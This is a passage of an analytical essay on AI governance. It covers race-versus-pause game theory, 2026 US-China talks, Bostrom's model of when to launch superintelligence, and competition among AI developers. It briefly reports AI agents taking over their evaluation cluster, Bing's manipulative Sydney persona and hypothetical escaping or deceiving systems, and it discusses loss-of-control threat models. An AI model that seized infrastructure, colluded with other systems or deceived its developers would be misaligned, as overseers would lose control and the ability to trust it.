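| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.275 | −0.325 |

When C is 1, racing gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma and the objection to a halt is correct. When C is 5, a state whose rival pauses gets 0.5 by pausing too and only 0.1 by racing. Pausing becomes the better response to a rival's pause when C rises above about 2.3, the point where the payoff from racing, 0.85 − 0.15C, equals 0.5. The general formula in the paper's appendix gives the same threshold for equal states as σ approaches zero.

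In this simplified case, a state does better to race if its rival is racing, however large C is. Pausing would guarantee that it lost the race and would leave the catastrophe risk at 15%. A high C therefore makes a mutual pause stable but not inevitable, because each state has to believe that the other is pausing.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumed risk. If racing carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, C would have to exceed 9 for the pause to hold. At 30%, it would only have to exceed about 0.7. Two governments could agree on how terrible a catastrophe would be and still disagree about pausing because one thought it much less likely.

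In Roussel and colleagues' full model, a state that races alone has better odds but can still lose. Their formulas give these thresholds for equal states at the three combinations of W and σ they graphed.

| W | σ | A state pauses if its rival pauses when C is above | A state pauses even if its rival races when C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

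The range below the lower threshold is called "Preemption" because both states race for fear of being overtaken. In the range between the thresholds, called "Trust", each state will pause if it expects the other to. In the range above the higher threshold, called "Safe Harmony", both pause without needing assurance.

In the fourth situation, "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. This happens only when one state is well ahead. With a gap of 0.2, W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, so it has little reason to take risks. The laggard would win only 12% of the time after a mutual pause but 38% if it raced alone. At these values, Subversion occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

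The simplified case is probably more realistic for a halt lasting years or decades. In the full model, racing gives a state only a modest boost over a rival that pauses, but a state that kept training larger models for ten years while its rival trained none would almost certainly win. The full model's lower thresholds, and the idea that a state might pause whatever its rival did, are therefore less reassuring than they seem.

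In this model, one of the two states still eventually builds superintelligence safely after a mutual pause, and if W is 1 the other gets nothing. A government that believed this would expect a 50% chance of total defeat even after honoring the agreement. A plan to share the benefits of superintelligence after the halt would make the agreement much more attractive. In the simplified case, the required C is about 3.3W − 1, so lowering W from 1 to 0.3 would lower the threshold from 2.3 to about zero.

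### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept the main assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous for three reasons.

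One danger is war, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack American data centers before the project was finished. Good secrecy would not solve this problem, because it would stop the rival from keeping up by stealing the research and so give it more reason to attack. Another danger is loss of control, since a system able to defeat every army in the world could also defeat its owner's army. The system would probably have improved very quickly too, leaving little time to work out how to control it. The third danger is that the few people in charge of such a system could overthrow their own government, defeating the project's purpose of defending democracy.

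Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back if p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

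That is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the 11% comes from payoffs they made up to illustrate the idea. In the simplified version of Roussel and colleagues' model, a state would need to be about 81% confident that its rival would keep to the halt if C were 3, 52% if C were 5 and 27% if C were 10. Inspections that satisfied a government with a strong fear of superintelligence might therefore not satisfy one that feared it less.

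Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It believes there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and it considers that outcome equally bad, so it builds. The United States would prefer to wait only if a treaty reduced the 20% chance to below 10%, which a treaty might do without detecting every violation.

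Countries often reject arms control because inspectors with enough access to detect cheating can also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian work and no economy would depend on it yet. Their argument is less convincing now than it was in 2024, because companies now sell highly capable general-purpose models, and the training run for next year's product may look much like one that leads to superintelligence.

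### Does the winner take everything?

Katzke and Futerman say that they assume a decisive military advantage rather than argue for it. This is fair in a reply to people who already believe in one, but their conclusion won't persuade anyone who doesn't. Roussel and colleagues let W vary but don't estimate it either. They cite work by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum that challenges the assumption of a decisive advantage. Dung is also one of Roussel's coauthors.

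There are good reasons to doubt that an early lead in AI would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman themselves note that it would be decisive only if it came suddenly and could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. If AI improved gradually, a state a few months behind would usually have time to catch up. By some measures Chinese models are already as capable as American ones, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). But nobody can rule out that AI will begin to improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

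A smaller winner's advantage makes racing for superintelligence less attractive, but it doesn't remove the ordinary reasons for building better AI. A government may want faster economic growth and stronger cyber defenses. It could reach superintelligence by approving one useful AI system after another, without ever deciding to race for it. The models don't capture this because each state chooses only once, between racing and pausing. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic version would have many moves, more players and the option of continuing with greater care. They also mention that American presidents face elections every four years, which may make a benefit this year count for more than a disaster in ten years.

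### Washington and Beijing in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown. Several of his rivals supported it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* in The Straits Times. Hassabis had already said in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in, according to *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* by the British peer Lord Hunt. A player in a trust dilemma would be expected to offer this kind of conditional support.

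President Trump refused. He said "Whoever wins AI, wins", called the industry's concerns a hoax and promised that robots would not take over the world. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, he believes that W is close to 1 and that the risk of catastrophe is close to zero. Racing is rational for anyone who believes both. Chinese promises to stop would not change that, however well inspectors could check them, but a year of alarming incidents might change his beliefs.

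David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that companies worried about their unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission. They could, but a joint slowdown is meant to keep any one company from losing ground to competitors by stopping alone.

The Chinese government didn't welcome the proposal either. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, and called for cooperation. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, described Amodei's essay as a Cold War playbook. Amodei had also asked the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, so the proposal would have had China slow down while staying behind the United States.

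Roussel and colleagues' model helps to explain why that is hard to accept. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the laggard needs a C of 1.6 to join a mutual pause if the two states are level, and 3.6 if the gap is 0.2. Export controls that widen the gap may therefore make China less willing to stop, even though they make stopping safer for the United States. The controls also limit what China can build if there is no agreement, so this doesn't make them a mistake. But an American president who wanted a joint halt might have to offer to relax some of them.

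Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Washington later in September. Senator Bernie Sanders had urged them to negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *'Hit brakes, ban superintelligence': US Senator warns Trump, Xi on AI race*. They agreed on much less, a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence, his new name for AI, "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Xi said only that AI must always remain under human control.

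The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and its attack on Chinese computers looked deliberate. Talks are also meant to cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Such exchanges may build some trust, and reports of serious incidents could persuade both governments that the danger is real. But neither government has promised any restraint, so there is none for the other to verify.

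The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. He added that competition for AI supremacy would not affect this agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions again that week. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned the military agreement. Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology.

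### What the polls show

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments may come to see the danger differently, because the public and many experts already do. In a Future of Life Institute poll published in October 2025, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In 2023, 61% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI threatened humanity's future, and 43% told YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned that it might cause human extinction. About 60% supported a six-month pause on the largest training runs.

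The 64% figure comes from an organization that campaigns for a ban, and the condition in the question makes it easy to agree with, since few people want an unsafe product of any kind. The question also didn't mention China. Some of those who agreed might have answered differently if told that China would carry on, as critics of a halt fear.

Governments have moved less steadily than Roussel and colleagues suggest. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which they treat as a sign of growing official concern. Public worry could still affect American policy through elections, particularly if a serious accident made AI a leading issue. Xi doesn't face competitive elections, and American polls don't show how he or the Chinese public would weigh the risks.

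## How long would it be worth waiting before building it?

If rival states did agree to a halt, they would have to decide how long it should last. About 62 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that advanced AI might help to cure. A longer halt gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but more people die before they can benefit from it. Bostrom (2026) quantifies this trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

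Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped develop the model in which racing teams cut corners on safety, compares building superintelligence with surgery that may be fatal, for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. Waiting for a better surgeon makes sense only for a limited time. His calculation counts only people who are alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and most of his results depend on that choice. The calculation is about delaying the technology, not about delaying rules.

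### Build it now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure aging, so that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. The average remaining life would then be about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

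(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The general version allows for life getting better as well as longer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching now gives people more quality-adjusted years when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

The 97% limit depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure aging. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The calculation also assumes that everybody gets the treatment. If one person in ten lived for 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the limit 77%. If only one person in a hundred benefited, the limit would be 25%.

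The 97% figure is the level of risk at which average life expectancy stops rising, and Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting that much. People don't usually decide whether to risk their lives based on an average. He notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

### When waiting stops paying

Developers could also wait while safety research reduces the risk. In a simplified case, suppose that a person's only aim is to live to see a successful launch. The person has a chance m of dying from ordinary causes each year. A launch today would end in catastrophe with probability p₀, and research shrinks that risk at rate k, so after t years it is p₀e^(−kt). The chance of living to see a success is

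e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt)).

When the risk is p, waiting reduces it by kp a year. Waiting also costs m(1 − p) a year, the chance of dying before a launch that would have worked. The gain and the cost are equal when

p = m/(m + k).

It is better to wait while the risk is above that level and to launch once the risk falls to it. Bostrom's formula gives the same rule if there is no discounting and life after a success is so good that the years before it hardly matter.

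With 40 years of remaining life, m is 1/40, or 0.025. The table starts from a 50% risk.

| Rate of safety progress (k) | Launch once the risk falls to | Wait | Chance of living to see a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 56% | None | 50% |
| 0.05 | 33% | 8.1 years | 54% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 9.2 years | 64% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 4.7 years | 85% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.9 years | 94% |

Slow and fast progress both shorten the wait. When k is 0.02, a year of waiting cuts the risk by about 1 percentage point but adds about 1.25 points in deaths before the launch, so there is no reason to wait. When k is 2, research removes nearly all the risk in under two years, and further waiting gains almost nothing. The longest wait, a little over nine years, comes when k is about 0.08.

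The death rate of 2.5% is probably too high. It assumes that people of every age are equally likely to die, but most people alive are young or middle-aged and will probably survive the next ten years. Sixty-two million deaths a year among roughly 8.2 billion people is a rate of about 0.76%. With that rate and k at 0.1, it would be worth waiting until the risk fell to 7%, which would take nearly 20 years instead of 9. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best wait is between 9 and 20 years. Even a planner who cared only about people alive today should therefore wait longer than Bostrom's figures suggest.

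The best wait also varies from person to person. With k at 0.1, someone with a life expectancy of 10 more years would want to launch immediately at a 50% risk, while someone with 60 more years would wait about 12 years. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the most to gain, so giving priority to the worst-off would mean launching sooner.

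### Bostrom's table of delays

Bostrom's fuller model counts years of life, including those before the launch. These are some of the delays it recommends.

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
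| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A reader who reran the model reported the mistake in a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write.

Most of the waits are shorter than the delay until 2040 that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed, and they end while the danger is still considerable. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch in the model is when the chance that the AI kills everyone has fallen to about 19%.

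Discounting future benefits strengthens the case for caution. Bostrom uses a discount rate of 3% a year to reflect that many people care less about a benefit the later it comes. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. For a choice between now and never, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and is expected to fall by 1% a year, a planner should wait 29 years, rather than launch immediately as they should without discounting. If the risk falls by 10% a year, discounting lengthens the wait only from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

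If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the first of those planners again launches at once and the second waits 6.7 years. When the improvement is large enough, a discount rate can favor an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life soon. Bostrom then assumes that each extra year of life adds slightly less value than the one before, as studies of patients' choices suggest, and the two waits become 4.4 and 8.4 years. The best launch date can therefore shift by decades depending on assumptions that nobody can check, particularly when safety research is slow.

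### Reach the capability fast, then pause

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it in their work, and to slow down later as they run out of easier problems. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and would carry a 50% risk if it were launched today.

| Stage | Length | Yearly cut in risk | Risk at the end |
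|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 5 years | 5% | 39% |
| Start of the pause | 0.3 years | 70% | 27% |
| Next stage of the pause | 1 year | 25% | 20% |
| Later stage | 5 years | 5% | 16% |

The best time to launch in this scenario is after a pause of 1.3 years, when the risk is 20%. The first four months of the pause reduce the risk by a larger proportion than the five years before it. If the planner could also bring AGI forward, the best plan in the model would be to skip the five years, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it.

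He also considers a pause that depends on test results. In his model, a system fails a test with a probability equal to its true risk, so testing can expose a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. When the planner doesn't know the starting risk, testing in the five-year scenario lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause because good results let the planner launch sooner.

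The advice to hurry toward AGI depends on rapid safety progress at the start of the pause. The 70% figure is an assumption, and nobody can measure the real one in advance. In the model, all the danger also comes at launch. If a system could escape or deceive its developers while they studied it, some of the danger would come before they had learned much, and reaching AGI early would be less attractive. Bostrom accepts that there may be a series of gradual releases rather than a single launch, but thinks the same considerations would apply.

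Someone would also have to pause development at the right time. A company with a lead could use it to take extra precautions, which Bostrom finds relatively attractive because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, shorter than the pauses that are usually optimal in his model. A longer pause would require government action, and he lists many ways it could go wrong. An exemption for national security might move the work into the military. A pause that came too early could look pointless and make people less willing to stop later. A pause could also become permanent, because those in charge might find a reason to extend it each time it was due to end.

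Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, causing a dangerous jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended. A halt that covered research and new chips, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, could prevent much of that. Several of Bostrom's other warnings, such as the one about secret projects, are likewise arguments more against a badly enforced pause than against pausing.

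### Counting future generations

The calculation is very different for someone who also cares about people not yet born. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives could exist if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. With about 10¹³ stars and 10¹⁰ people around each, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Still, reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of 10 million years would use up no more than about 1% of the time available.

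The rule from the simplified case, p = m/(m + k), applies to humanity as well as to a person. For humanity, the loss from waiting, m, is the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first, or the small share of the future that each year of delay uses up. If the risk again starts at 50% and k is 0.1, the waits are as follows.

| Who or what could lose by waiting | Loss per year (m) | Launch once the risk falls to | Wait |
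|---|---|---|---|
| A person with 40 years left on average | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
| Humanity, if other dangers carry a 1% yearly risk of extinction | 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| Humanity, if that risk is 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| Humanity, with a billion years ahead and no other dangers | One part in a billion | One in 100 million | 177 years |

Even the most patient planner in the table launches eventually, though safety research can't be expected to keep up the same pace for 177 years. Such a planner's strongest reason to hurry is the danger from other sources, such as engineered pandemics. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) built a model of this kind and was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He noted that selfish actors should be willing to accept more risk.

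Bostrom's two papers differ mainly in whose interests they count. He had already written in 2003 that someone who cared only about existing people would have to weigh the danger of extinction against the danger of dying of old age first. His 2026 paper works out that balance and leaves the view that also counts future people for later work.

Someone who values future generations even modestly could choose a much longer wait. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. With a starting risk of 20% that fell by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch would drop from about 19% to 6%. In every case where the original model recommended launching immediately, the wait became at least four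 years.

### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers a similar question in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He imagines a planner who decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk each year of killing everyone. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, which economists also treat as a measure of risk aversion.

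Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly consumption. If that value starts at six times consumption, the planner should stop using the AI at the following points.

| How much well-being each doubling of consumption adds | Years of AI | Total rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
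|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the last doubling | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

In the first row, people still gain so much from getting richer that a one-in-three chance of extinction seems worth it. In the other rows, people soon have most of what money can give them, and their lives become too valuable to risk for more. If the yearly risk were 2%, the planner would never turn the AI on in any of the three cases.

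This result changes if AI also lowers death rates by curing disease. Jones's planner then tolerates far more risk, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra goods do. Someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer should therefore be much more cautious than someone who expects it to cure aging. Bostrom's case for launching soon depends on such a cure.

Jones's planner decides how long to run the AI, while a government might want to pause first and use it later. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *'The AI Dilemma'* to allow for safety progress during a pause. He found a mistake in his code the following year, and in the corrected version, pausing is the better choice in some cases.

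### Should only people alive today count?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and then uses that limitation as what Häggström calls a deniability clause, since Bostrom can always say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström worries that politicians and company leaders will adopt the conclusion and forget that it depends on that view. The paper says that it supports no particular policy, but it also offers a slogan about what to do, which is likely to spread further than the disclaimer.

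Bostrom defended the exercise in replies on LessWrong. He wrote that he doesn't think only existing people matter, but that the idea may be one part of a sensible moral view and so deserves study. He added that governments in practice come closer to serving their current citizens than to counting all possible future people equally, since they spend much less on preventing climate change than on benefits for people alive now.

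Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. His argument is the stronger one. Few voters would be indifferent to a policy that kept everyone now alive comfortable but made them the last generation, and the calculation with a 10% sacrifice shows that even modest concern for later generations lengthens the wait by years.

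People also care about more than how long and how well they live. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom had considered people's concern for their families and thought its effects might roughly cancel out, because caring about grandchildren favors waiting and caring about aging parents favors hurrying. This argument doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue, which he left to a separate analysis of extinction.

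Another reader compared two versions of the 97% gamble. In one, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the other, 97% of people die for certain and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Both give the same average life expectancy. Almost anyone would call the second monstrous, even though its survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the simple model identifies only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that deliberately killing people may be worse than letting a risky technology go ahead. This is a fair defense of the arithmetic, but in making it Bostrom concedes that life expectancy alone can't decide the question.

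Häggström would also require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban. A surgical patient normally decides whether to take the risk, but with superintelligence a few companies or governments would be deciding for billions of people. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss what would give anyone the right to do that. A vote wouldn't protect the minority who refused, but it would stop the people most eager to build superintelligence from deciding for everyone.

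### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom's argument is weaker if medicine can extend life without superintelligence. Several forum readers complained that he estimates safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He does calculate how it would change the best pause, supposing that death rates fall to the level of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as AGI exists, before anyone launches it. If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If the starting risk is 80%, it grows from 2.2 to 7.4 years, or to 22 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%.

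Confidence that the treatment is coming soon could be enough to justify a longer wait. Bostrom gives the example of becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to put off AGI for 50 years, since most people alive could still expect to see it, and the wait would harm them no more than a ten-year wait would now.

In his replies on LessWrong, Bostrom welcomed longevity research as a good way to make a longer delay worthwhile, but noted that progress had been slow. Readers also suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom thought existing methods had a reasonable chance of preserving people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. He also noted that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill people during a long wait, however good their medicine was.

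Less powerful AI, such as Aguirre's "Tool AI", might speed up the medical research. If it cut death rates substantially, it would be worth waiting much longer for anything more powerful. But new treatments would still have to go through clinical trials and reach patients around the world, so few of today's oldest people would benefit in time. Most of the harm from a long delay would fall on them, while the young would gain most from a safer launch.

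## What happens if advanced AI is left to competition?

A society that goes ahead with advanced AI has to decide who may build and own it. Under competitive use, many firms, states and individuals build and own it in competition with one another, under ordinary law. This option doesn't require anyone to negotiate a halt or choose a launch date, but nobody steers the overall result, so its merit depends on how good the results of competition alone are.

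### From no special rules to compulsory insurance

The loosest version of leaving AI to competition has no rules written specifically for AI. When the White House asked for advice on AI policy, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, told it to do nothing. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he called for a global free market in AI, with the usual laws and legal liability to deter harm. He took this position partly because he distrusts government. He thinks it does well at supplying things people use every day, such as water and roads, but badly where people have little experience, as with nuclear energy.

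Hanson considers two AI policies better than doing nothing, but he left them out of his answer because he feared that officials would hear only that there was a problem. One is insurance against robots taking people's jobs. The other is "foom liability", named after a slang word for an AI suddenly improving itself beyond control. It would make developers pay extra when an AI did harm in a way that resembled the start of such runaway improvement.

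Ordinary liability gives companies too little incentive to prevent accidents that cause more damage than they can pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a system with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion. But the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $1 billion, and it has 1% of the incentive it should have to prevent the accident. Compulsory insurance and heavy damages for smaller accidents of the same kind would narrow this gap a little, but neither would help if no courts survived the accident.

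In the United States, at least, the market is already some way from Hanson's ideal. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" before the public release in July 2026. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, in June the government stopped Anthropic for about two and a half weeks from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners.

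### The case for many owners

Some people fear a monopoly on AI more than AI itself. Duncan (2026), a software engineer, argues in *Who Owns the Machines?* that rogue superintelligence is the wrong thing to worry about. His main fears are cheap AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure and a handful of companies using public alarm to lock everyone else out. Rules can shut out smaller companies. A license that costs $10 million is a small expense for Google but may be unaffordable for a company with twenty employees.

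A market can also concentrate without regulation, because frontier models are expensive to train. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, has pointed out that if a few companies each ran a million copies of their smartest models, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Giving a billion people access to the same three models would spread the benefits of AI widely without spreading control over it, so the number of different models matters as well as the number of users.

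The science fiction writer David Brin proposes that AI systems police one another. In a 2023 essay for Wired, he compared this to how modern societies restrain powerful people, by setting companies, courts, journalists and lawyers against each other so that each gains from exposing the others' misconduct. Someone threatened by a clever AI could turn to a rival AI, just as someone threatened by a clever lawyer hires another lawyer. Brin also proposes giving each AI a registered identity tied to a particular piece of hardware, so that it would have a reputation to lose.

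Competing AI systems can police one another only if they differ, are about equally strong, and gain more from reporting misconduct than from joining in. Copies of one model share its faults. They may also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they took over the cluster running their evaluation. One system could also become much stronger than the rest.

Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk, pressed that last point in *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*. His guest, Craig Kaplan, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Kaplan believes that giving millions of people a personal superintelligence would lower it to less than 1%, and that linking these systems so they check each other's work would lower it to less than 0.01%. Shapira asked whether peaceful AIs could survive next to a "Caesar" AI that wanted to conquer the universe.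 Kaplan's figures are hard to believe without a good answer, because a network of checks is weakest against a member that can beat all the others. But a single dominant AI would have no rivals to check it. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this choice in *Pick Your Poison*, an interview with Cognitive Revolution.

Wide use also exposes faults that laboratory study misses. In early 2023, people talking to Microsoft's Bing chatbot came across a personality that called itself Sydney, which was emotionally volatile and sometimes manipulative or hostile. Companies now usually adjust their models to prevent this. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published conversations became part of the training data for later models, and that a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behavior in models from other companies. Public use therefore helped to spread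 the fault it had revealed. The damage was small in this case, but learning by use is a much worse method for faults that do serious harm the first time.

### Favoring defense

In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples include cleaner indoor air to stop epidemics and software that can be mathematically proven free of certain bugs. He argues that where defense is easy, many independent groups can coexist without a strong central power to keep the peace.

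Competition needs good defenses against the misuse of AI and accidents with it. Without them, giving more people access soon becomes reckless, even if most of those people are trustworthy. Suppose a million people have access to a dangerous AI, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, deliberately or by accident. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 63% a year. If defenses prevent 99% of these catastrophes, it falls to about 1%.

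The market alone will probably supply too little defense. A company that cleans the air in its offices also protects its workers' families and neighbors, who don't pay for it. Governments would have to subsidize such work, a modest departure from pure competition. Buterin, a leading champion of decentralized technology, has gone further. In January 2025 he proposed making people liable for harm done with AI and, if that proved too weak, preparing the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

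### Do companies compete on safety?

Dario Amodei (2026) thinks that competition can raise standards as well as lower them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that some careful practice is possible and market-like pressure pushes its rivals to copy it. The phrase doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment, where he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that a race to the bottom is also very real, and that a company has more influence on its rivals if it leads, although leading speeds up the whole field.

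Amodei is defending his own company's strategy, but some evidence supports him. In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety policy that listed levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then wrote their own frameworks. Mowshowitz acknowledges in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that California and New York later put the idea into law. He reports in *AI #197* that Anthropic more recently promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and that OpenAI has since agreed to some version of this. However, the White House had urged similar steps, so competition may not be why the companies acted.

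In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its 2023 policy, dropping a commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's main reason as a collective action problem, since the risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

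Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, each have an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers disagreed about whether the original pledge was meant to hold if other companies carried on. If it wasn't, the retreat from it is smaller than it looks, but the pledge was weaker than many people thought.

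Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute fears this will pressure more companies to lower their standards, as 민 (2026) reported in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* for the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

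The Future of Life Institute has graded most of these companies twice within a year. The grades below come from its two-page summary, *AI Safety Index* (2026).

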